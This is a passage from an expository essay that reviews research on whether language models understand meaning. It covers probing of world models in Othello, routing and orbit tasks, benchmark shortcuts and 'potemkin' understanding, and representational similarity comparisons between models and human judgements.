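Every probe did worse with the changed meanings. The drop is small when left and right are swapped, as expected, because a probe could extract the robot's true path from the activations and mirror it. The larger drop in the last column is good evidence that the activations fit the real meanings better than the changed ones. But the most powerful probe still scored 76.1% there, so it could compute much of the answer itself, and its score of 82.3% with the real meanings overstates what the model represents.

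The result counts against Bender and Koller's condition, because prediction alone led the model to represent something about what commands do. The evidence is less complete than for Othello because Jin and Rinard did not edit the activations to see whether the programs changed, so they tested the information condition but not the use condition. The probes' accuracy rose closely in step with the model's ability to write correct programs, which suggests a connection, but better training could also have improved both.

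### Good directions from an impossible map

A model can contain accurate information about a situation without treating it consistently. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example of almost perfect predictions made without any world model. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that names a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

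A more realistic test used routes between Manhattan intersections, generated from the start and end points of taxi rides. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random wandering. The models' next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and probes could read the current intersection from their activations with 91% to 99% accuracy. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

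To test whether the models had a consistent map, Vafa and colleagues used a theorem about systems with a finite number of states. A traveller's state here is the current intersection together with the destination. Let q be a state and s a sequence of directions that leads to it. The model has recovered the map if, for every q and every such s,

L_model(s) = L_map(q)

L_map(q) is the set of continuations the map allows from q. L_model(s) is the set of continuations after s in which the model gives each turn a probability above 1%. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two different states have at least one continuation that is allowed from only one of them. That continuation may be long, so a test of single turns can miss the difference.

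This gives two checks. The first, compression, uses two routes to the same state. Going north and then east around a block leads to the same corner as going east and then north, so the model should allow the same onward routes after both. The second, distinction, uses routes to two different states and looks for the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows only from the first state. Precision is the share of the continuations the model distinguishes in this way that are in fact legal only from the first state.

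Vafa and colleagues also tested the model on detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced its choice with a random legal one and let it continue. A valid route to the destination always remained.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
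| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

They then tried to draw a map that would fit each model's directions. The map for the random-wandering model has streets that are supposed to run north-west but head east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the model made them. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random mistakes don't fully explain the model's map.

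The striking picture of the impossible map comes from the model that coped best with detours, which still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. The distinction scores are a better guide to which models break down. They also show that a model can represent its location without reliably using it. The probe could find the intersection in the shortest-route model nine times out of ten, yet the model often failed to work out what followed from being there.

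The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both of these checks and played almost perfectly after forced moves. The version trained on tournament games failed to treat most pairs of openings that lead to the same board as equivalent, and it broke down at the first forced move. Random games and random routes include situations that skilled players and sensible drivers avoid, which may be why models trained on them learn more of the underlying structure. But the random datasets were also much larger, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

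### A rule for clock arithmetic

The clearest example of principled understanding is a one-layer model that learned addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Beckmann and Queloz describe this model, from another 2023 study led by Neel Nanda, which learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves a remainder of 13.

The model first memorised the training examples and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%. The researchers found that it now treated each number as an angle and added the angles. To choose an answer c for the sum of a and b, it computed roughly

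score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k takes several values. For the correct answer, 13, a + b − c is 113, so every cosine equals 1. For 14, the term with k = 1 is 0.998, which is almost as high. A term with k = 40 would be −0.61. Adding several terms therefore makes the right answer stand out.

This procedure covers every possible sum, including ones that were not in the training data, and is very different from the way people add. Experiments that removed parts of the network confirmed that the model relied on it. The model switched to it only when training included a penalty for large weights, which gradually removed the memorised answers. Without that penalty, training does little to replace memorised answers once the model gets its training questions right.

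### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

They trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, cutting each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treating each bin as a token. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match. The state that matters in Newton's physics consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To see whether the model relied on it, Vafa and colleagues used what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a model generalises from a few examples:

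1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and calculate it for 100 examples.
2. Train a copy of the model further on those examples.
3. Record the copy's answers for other orbits.
4. Repeat this with 100 invented quantities, and check whether orbits in similar states tend to get similar answers.

The model did poorly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

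They also trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which should follow

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the model's answers. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. When the same procedure received answers based on the true state, it recovered Newton's law every time.

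The experiment showed that the model's skill at predicting orbits did not carry over to forces. The strange formulas are not evidence that the network contains those laws, because a program that has to fit a short formula to inaccurate answers will produce something odd.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure to how the model received its data. Neighbouring coordinate bins started with unrelated vectors, and the trained model had learned only roughly which bins were close together. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force. They gave a new model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions it could use.

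With 100 positions, linear probes could read the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force was almost perfect (about 0.999) and the ellipse less so (about 0.9). Basic mechanics explains the difference. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

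A model given only two positions needs the acceleration, which depends on the force, to predict the next one, while a model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The ellipse method was also more accurate because it was less sensitive to noise.

So a model can predict well because it has found real structure, without finding the structure physicists care about. Liu and colleagues ran a simpler experiment than the original, with a single planet and a fixed strength of gravity. They relied on probes and did not test whether the two-position model would apply the force to new problems, which was the original question.

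### Many mechanisms at once

In the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler method works when few squares are empty, perhaps checking what surrounds each one. But when they edited the model's internal representation of the board in late positions, its moves still changed to match, so it seems to use both the simpler method and the board.

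Othello-GPT may also compute the board itself from many small rules. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics", separate rules that each cover a small part of the board, though it could not rule out a single compact algorithm as well. A person would work out the board by replaying the game move by move, but the model has only eight layers, too few to do this for a game that can last 60 moves. For a network that computes mostly in parallel, using many local rules may be a sensible solution.

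Beckmann and Queloz see an important difference between models and people. Someone who has found a simple rule usually stops using the clumsier methods it replaces, whereas a model can keep memorised answers, rough shortcuts and a general procedure side by side and combine their results. The same model may rely on a general procedure for one question and a shortcut for the next, so the useful question is which mechanisms produce a particular answer.

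Whether a bag of rules counts as a world model depends on the definition. The rules explain how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board, and the editing experiments show that it then uses that state to choose moves. If that is enough, Othello-GPT has a world model, even though it computes the board with many separate rules. Vafa and colleagues also require the model to use the board when it learns something new.

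The Othello results are mixed. On the inductive bias probe, a model trained on move lists did no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and did worse at telling different boards apart. When similar models were then trained to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged, as if they kept only as much of the board as their original task required. But when the new task was to say which colour had more discs, the model trained on move lists reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for one that started from scratch. Training on move lists had therefore taught it something about the board that helped with a different task.

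### From small models to large ones

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All of them learned the layout of the board, and the features they learned were very similar, so the finding does not depend on one small network. But Yuan and Søgaard trained the models on Othello, so their results do not show that a general-purpose model represents everything it reads about as well as these models represent the board.

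Researchers have found similar mechanisms in general-purpose models. Beckmann and Queloz report that large models also add ordinary numbers by combining several repeating patterns, much as the small model did for clock arithmetic. In 2025, Anthropic researchers developed ways to trace circuits for particular prompts. A circuit is a group of components that carry out a computation together. They found circuits in Claude models for planning a poem, reaching a medical diagnosis and refusing unsafe requests. One circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the number of characters written so far with the line length to determine when to start a new line. The later experiment that changed a planned rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6 is consistent with these findings. However, tracing a circuit for one prompt does not show how often the model uses it.

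Large models' representations of the world may also be patchier than Othello-GPT's. Othello has 64 squares, three possible states for each, and no hidden information. Ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes, and people write it for a purpose, so it resembles tournament games and shortest routes more than random play. But large models train on far more text, and developers train them further on tasks where wrong answers lead to changes in the weights.

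Few studies have directly tested whether large models are consistent, and those are already old. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further statements were possible. It scored 0.21 on this measure, called compression, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53.

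In 2025 Vafa and colleagues gave the force problem to OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. This is weak evidence that the models lacked a grasp of Newton's law, because the prompt did not label the numbers as forces. A physics student could know the law and still fail to recognise ten unlabelled numbers as gravitational forces.

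## Testing understanding by questions and tasks

Most evidence about large models comes from their answers, because anyone can ask a chatbot questions but few people can examine its activations. A model can answer a question correctly without understanding it, so researchers have tried to write questions that a model could answer reliably only if it understood them.

### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of whether a program understands language. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" is the suitcase. The program is given one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to identify what the pronoun refers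 to. Guessing gives a score of 50%, and people score about 95%.

The pairing defeats many crude strategies. A program that always picked the most recent noun would choose "suitcase" for both sentences and get only one right. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, he ruled out a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A program could guess that "it" meant the racecar because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The remaining sentences seemed to require common sense, such as knowing that an object won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small.

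The best program at the only formal competition, held in 2016, scored 58% on a related set of pronoun questions. In 2019, researchers began further training language models, already pretrained on ordinary text, on similar pronoun questions. Vid Kocijan and his co-authors reached 72.5% on the standard 273 sentences in May, and another team reached 90.1% in November.

Kocijan then wrote a review of the challenge with Ernest Davis, who had written most of the schemas, and three others, including Levesque's collaborator Leora Morgenstern. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, conclude that models had beaten the test without showing that they had common sense. They give several reasons:

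- Word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences, despite Levesque's rule. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People often talk about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees.
- When Elazar and colleagues tightened the scoring and corrected for such flaws in 2021, the models' accuracy fell significantly.
- Models that identified the right noun often could not pick out the correct explanation for their choice.
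- The schemas covered only a small part of common sense, and a model trained on pronoun questions might be unable to use what it had learned for anything else.

Kocijan and colleagues attribute the mistake to assuming that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever techniques for the challenge "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever".

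Bender and Koller's suggestion that accurate translation might not require understanding is open to the complaint that they changed the standard once models had met it. Kocijan and colleagues have a better case, since they identify specific ways to get right answers without common sense, and scores fell when researchers removed some of these shortcuts. But their evidence mostly concerns models from around 2019. It shows that the test was weak, but leaves open whether later models have common sense.

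### Shortcuts and contamination

The roof sentence contains a shortcut. A model that relies on the link between "roof" and "repaired" can also answer new questions with similar associations. Contamination is a different problem, in which the training data contain test questions or close copies of them, so a model may remember the answers.

New questions prevent contamination, but they may contain the same shortcuts as the old ones if people write them in the same way. Randomly splitting one collection into training and test questions can also leave the same shortcuts in both sets. To expose a shortcut, a tester has to write questions for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

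Contamination is hard to avoid because researchers publish their tests. Davis put his schemas on the web, where anyone could collect them as training text, though he kept another 60 unpublished. In a popular version of the challenge, the training questions overlapped heavily with the standard 273 sentences.

### Answering from the pattern of a sentence

Shortcuts can involve grammar as well as words. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The second question makes no sense, but it has the same sequence of parts of speech as the first (adverb, verb, name, verb).

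To study this in a controlled way, they trained OLMo-2 models further on facts from Wikipedia, using a different grammatical pattern for each kind of fact. Sentences linking a place to its country always had one pattern, for example, and those linking a work to its genre had another. They then varied the wording, and also put facts of one kind into the pattern of another. The largest model they trained, with 13 billion weights, had these accuracies:

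| Wording | Usual pattern for that kind of fact | Pattern from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same grammar | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Same meaning, different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The results with antonyms are the clearest evidence that the model used a shortcut. The antonyms reversed or destroyed the meaning of the sentence, but the model gave the original answer as often as it did with synonyms. The nonsense question about Paris is not very typical, because accuracy with random words was only 0.13.

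The experiment's design encouraged the shortcut. The training sentences indicated that two things were associated but not how, so the grammatical pattern was often the best clue to which fact was wanted. The result shows that models can learn to rely on grammar and disregard the words, but not that they tend to do so when the words are informative.

The evidence from models that Shaib and colleagues did not train themselves is weaker. When GPT-4o classified the sentiment of short texts, its accuracy on instructions reworded with synonyms was 0.69 for "in-domain" patterns and 0.36 for "cross-domain" ones. But a pattern counted as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, so a model that found some instructions harder than others, for any reason, would show a similar gap. Shaib and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and they call the GPT-4o results speculative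 because they could not confirm what OpenAI had trained the model on.

### Potemkins

A teacher can check whether a student understands haiku, poems with lines of five, seven and five syllables, by asking a few questions. This works because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5, for instance, will get every example wrong in the same way. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests designed for people are valid for language models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

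They define the idea formally. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

which gives 1 to strings that it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f\*, the interpretations that people might have form the set F_h, and those that models might have form the set F_l. A keystone set, S, is a minimal set of questions that only people with the correct interpretation answer correctly:

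if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A model has potemkin understanding if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S but f ≠ f\*. Each string that such a model gets wrong is called a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

Suppose people have only three ideas of what a haiku is: the correct one, a 5-8-5 poem, or any three-line poem.

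| Poem | Correct interpretation | "5-8-5" | "Any three lines" | A model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-8-5, about rain | Not a haiku | Haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| 5-7-5, about rain | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| 5-7-5, about trains | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |

The first poem is a keystone by itself, because only people with the correct interpretation reject it. The model also rejects it, but then makes a mistake about the poem on trains. This mistake is a potemkin, because nobody with one of the three human interpretations would make it after getting the first poem right.

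Mancoridis and colleagues point out that keystones are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h. It would be enough for F_l to be a subset of F_h, since models need not be able to misunderstand in every way that humans can.

### How often models failed to apply their definitions

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and collected 3,159 labelled data points. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. They then asked the model to use the concept by classifying examples, generating an example that met certain constraints, and editing a text so that it did or did not fit.

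GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it supplied "soft". It also recognised, when asked, that the two words do not rhyme.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate measures how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly. Classification was a yes-or-no task on which guessing would score 50%, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing:

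potemkin rate for classification = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 0.55 / 2 = 27.5% of the answers were wrong.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

Models therefore made more mistakes when generating and editing than when classifying, although the potemkin rate is highest for classifying. A critical LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues scaled only the classification results. Another version of their paper gives an overall classification rate of 0.44, which seems to be an error because the seven models' rates average 0.55.

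A model might fail because its idea of a concept is consistent but mistaken, or because it has no consistent idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked them whether it was an example. A person who consistently but wrongly thought that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables would agree with their own earlier answers. Across nine models, the answers conflicted in about 11% of cases, from 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

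Mancoridis and colleagues also ran an automated test on exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. Its grades were wrong about 31% of the time. They call this a lower bound on potemkins, because a model may also fail to notice its mistakes. But that assumes every wrong grade comes from misunderstanding the concept. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers would be third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong. Someone who knows what a cousin is could make the same mistake by losing count of the generations.

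### Objections to the potemkin results

The most serious objection is that nobody gave people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues describe GPT-4o's answers about rhyme as "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give", but the LessWrong critic points out that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. A music student might define sonata form correctly and fail to recognise it in a concert. If people who could define these concepts also misclassified a quarter of the examples, a correct definition would not be reliable evidence of understanding in people either. The critic doubts that people would do so badly, but this is a guess without human scores.

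Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one definition may be too weak a keystone, so they repeated the analysis with one that also required several correct classifications. They found only modest improvement. But they credited a model with understanding only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would do this only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so this standard cannot distinguish occasional slips from a mistaken concept.

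Some of the concepts also depend on sound. A language model receives "out" and "soft" as tokens rather than sounds, so a mistake about rhyme may reflect a gap in its information about pronunciation, even if it understands what a rhyme scheme is. Such a gap cannot explain failures in game theory. In the psychology tasks, the labels are open to dispute because experts had to decide whether posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" showed particular biases.

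Another problem with the formal definition is that it assigns each model a single interpretation, f. The conflicting answers suggest that some models treat the same string differently on different occasions, so these models may have no single f to compare with the correct one.

The experiment is still good evidence that these models could define a concept correctly and still misuse it. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and there seems to be no direct replication on models from 2026. The most similar recent test uses imaginary worlds with altered laws of physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed the full test in all five attempts. Typically, a model correctly named the altered law, a steady exponential decay, and then used an ordinary physical formula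 that did not fit it. So newer models can also state a rule and fail to apply it, at least when the rule conflicts with much of what they learned in training. Familiar concepts such as rhyme should be easier to apply.

### Asking the same thing in different words

If a model answers according to the meaning of a question, it should give the same answer when a tester rewords or translates the question. A model that answers in English that whales are mammals and in Finnish that they are fish is responding to something besides the meaning. The cause might be a weak grasp of Finnish rather than a poor understanding of whales. A tester can partly check this by having the model translate the question and then answer its own translation.

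Consistency is not enough for understanding, since a program that always printed "yes" would be perfectly consistent. Models can also be more consistent than people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that on a test called ValueConsistency, people gave matching answers to differently worded versions of a question about 85% of the time. One of the nine models did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight always did. People are also sensitive to the order of the options. When researchers reversed the options in a question about interest in politics, the share of people choosing the option that had originally come first fell by 4.4 percentage points. The drop was 10.6 points for a Mistral model and 0.3 for an OpenAI model.

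People change their answers even when the wording stays the same. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers asked people everyday reasoning questions, such as where Chicago is relative to Ali after he faces it and then turns right. They later repeated the questions each person had got wrong, and the first and second answers were only moderately consistent. Inconsistency is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks understanding, unless the model is less consistent than people on the same questions.

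### Correct and falsified definitions

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested whether models could tell correct definitions from subtly wrong ones. They took definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and automatically altered 4,618 of them. They deleted a phrase from 2,678. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets a neural network's structure and how it is trained, and the falsified version left out the mention of a neural network. In the other 1,940, they replaced words with related ones, such as changing "terms" to "relation" in the definition of "ontology".

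They expected models to recognise nearly all the correct definitions, which were probably in the training data, and to miss many of the subtle changes in the falsified ones. Instead, all five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were better at rejecting falsified definitions than at accepting correct ones. Most tended to look for faults and sometimes invented them. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which often noticed real problems but accepted the definition anyway.

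The experiment shows why a test needs both correct and falsified definitions. Suppose a model rejects 95% of falsified definitions and accepts 50% of correct ones. Its score on the falsified definitions alone would look excellent, but its average across both kinds is 72.5%. A program that rejected everything would score 100% on the falsified definitions and average 50%.

It is less clear that the wrong answers came from misunderstanding the terms. The prompt was a question about whether a technical definition was correct, with no reference to the standard. Ejaz and colleagues note that other glossaries define the same terms in different words, and an expert might object that an official definition is too loose. Many engineers might also still accept a definition after a phrase has been automatically deleted from it. Having experienced engineers judge the same definitions with the same prompt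 would show how much of the disagreement is reasonable.

### Working out what a user meant

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the speaker's communicative intent. Most tests don't measure this directly, because researchers don't know what the speaker had in mind. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to use chatbots for tasks of their own choosing and to record why they sent their messages and how they reacted to the replies. The chatbot could not see these notes. Someone who asked for help preparing for a trip, for example, might note that they were anxious because they had little experience of travelling abroad.

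The researchers then gave the conversations to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked them to infer these thoughts. Another model scored each guess from 1 to 5 on how closely its meaning matched what the user had written. The three models averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap.

These low scores don't show that the models misunderstood the messages. Jin and colleagues explain that several reasons or reactions could fit the same conversation, and that the right one often depends on facts the user never mentioned. Giving the three models the recorded thoughts raised their average score for predicting the user's next message from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100, which suggests that the thoughts contained information missing from the conversation.

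A user's private reason for asking can also differ from their communicative intent. The anxious traveller was asking for help with a trip, and a listener could understand that request without guessing at the anxiety. The experiment measures how well models infer what users leave unsaid, which matters for an assistant but goes beyond understanding the meaning of users' words. To learn whether models are bad at this kind of inference, researchers would need to know how well other people guess from the same conversations.

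### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Newer models can solve very hard problems and still fail at some easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people should find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variants that require the same ability. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times.

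On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The stricter measure is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, making 16 correct answers in all. For one question with c correct answers out of six, the probability that four tries chosen from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With six correct answers the result is 1, and with five it is 5/15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of the results for its four questions. A model that made one mistake in 24 tries would therefore be right 96% of the time but score only 33% for that family. On this measure the top five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

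A model can score low because its answers vary from one try to the next or because it gets a few questions wrong every time. Averaged over all 18 models, each cause accounts for about half of the shortfall. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was highly consistent, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and 97.5% correctly on all four tries. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have answered all 16 questions correctly in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. Most of its errors must therefore have come from a few questions that it almost always got wrong.

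Most of the errors are weak evidence of whether models understand words. Misreading an image caused 73% of wrong answers, and someone who miscounts partly hidden mugs can still know what a mug is. Models that failed one question in a family were only slightly more likely to fail the others, so they are unlikely to have lacked the concept involved.

The errors on altered puzzles are more relevant to comprehension. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, overlooking the detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed. A model that relied on a remembered solution would make this kind of mistake, but people sometimes make it too. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about a treaty from an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

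People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects, which people found easy. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, though the two groups' scores came from partly different sets of questions. These results still support the premise behind potemkins, that a model's errors can follow a different pattern from a person's.

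The results don't show that people are more reliable than models overall. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had failed it during development and at least three out of four people had answered the original version correctly. Although this selection favored people, they answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, less than the top five models scored on the full set. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. If their errors were random at that rate, people would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time. Their errors are probably not random, so the real figure could be quite different.

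### Designing a better test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model understands the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something only because of what one has already spent on it. Asking for a definition would not be enough, so she could write pairs of short stories that differ in one detail. In one story, Ann stays at a dull film because her ticket cost £15. In the other, her ticket cost the same, but she stays because a friend is driving her home afterwards. Only the first story shows the fallacy. If the model must classify both stories correctly to pass, it would pass 25% of the time by guessing randomly and never by always answering "fallacy".

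The researcher should also anticipate shortcuts. A model might look for mentions of money, so some stories should contain the fallacy without money, such as one about a man who no longer wants the scarf he is knitting but finishes it because he has already done half. Others should mention a past payment that has nothing to do with the decision. She should keep the stories unpublished, reword them, and ask about each one several times. To test whether the model can use the concept in other ways, she could ask it to write its own examples and advise people in Ann's position.

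People should then take the same test, with the same wording, scoring and access to tools. If the test is meant to show whether a correct definition predicts correct use, the model should be compared with people who have also given a correct definition. If the model classifies 70% of the pairs correctly and these people classify 95% correctly, the model has a weakness that they lack. If they classify only 72% correctly, the model's score is little evidence of a weakness specific to the model.

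Repeated questions are harder to make equivalent for people and models, because a person remembers the previous attempt and a model usually doesn't. The researcher could leave several weeks between sessions, or give people new stories with the same structure. She would also need to report how often people changed their answers, so that a model's inconsistency could be compared with theirs.

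## How closely model meanings match human ones

The sunk-cost test compares a model's answers with correct ones. Researchers can also compare which concepts a model and people treat as similar. This second comparison is mainly evidence about whether a model's understanding is human-like, since a model could pass the sunk-cost test and still relate concepts in ways no person would.

### Comparing two tables of similarities

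Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares how a brain and a language model each relate words to one another. It does not require matching their parts, which would be impossible because no neuron corresponds to a particular number in the model's activations. A researcher chooses a set of words, measures how similar each pair is within each system, and correlates the two sets of results. Søgaard calls this second-order similarity because it concerns how a system organises its concepts, not what any one of them is like.

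Here is an example with three words and invented similarity scores:

| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| red, blue | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| orange, blue | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If p stands for the person's scores, m for a model's, and p̄ and m̄ for their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

The person's scores average 0.4 and Model A's average 0.7. The numerator of the correlation is 0.4 × 0.2 + (−0.1) × 0 + (−0.3) × (−0.2) = 0.14, and the denominator is √(0.26 × 0.08) = 0.144, so r is 0.97. Model A's scores are all higher than the person's, but the correlation is still high because the two sets of scores follow nearly the same pattern. Model B rates red and blue as the most similar pair, and its correlation with the person's scores is −0.69.

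Three pairs are far too few for a real study. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of words, since n words give n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Researchers can also correlate ratings of single words, such as how strongly people associate each word with smell. Either way, they need to compare the result with how closely people agree with one another, because that agreement is not perfect.

### Colour

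Colour makes a good test because scientists have measured how people see it. The CIELAB system gives each colour three coordinates, and the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared these distances with the vectors of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early language models trained only on text.

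Abdou and colleagues used 18 common colour terms, which make 153 pairs. To keep the context constant, they put every term into the same 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the resulting vectors. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which reflects how similarly two lists order their items. The best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached 0.24 and 0.23. A τ of 0.24 means that about 62% of comparisons between pairs had the same order, where chance would give 50%. When they shuffled the colour coordinates, no significant correlation remained.

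So the models had learned something about how colours look, but the match was loose and came mostly from broad groups. For example, BERT placed "violet" near "purple" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "black", as CIELAB does, but the order within groups did not match consistently. Simpler methods also captured much of this structure. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.23.

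### Six kinds of sensory judgement

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly for similarity ratings. For colours, the prompt contained codes such as #FF0000 (pure red), along with three examples of human ratings. They averaged ten ratings per pair from each model.

| Domain | What people and models compared | Highest correlation with people |
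|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 musical tones | 0.92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 recordings of speech sounds | 0.57 (GPT-4) |
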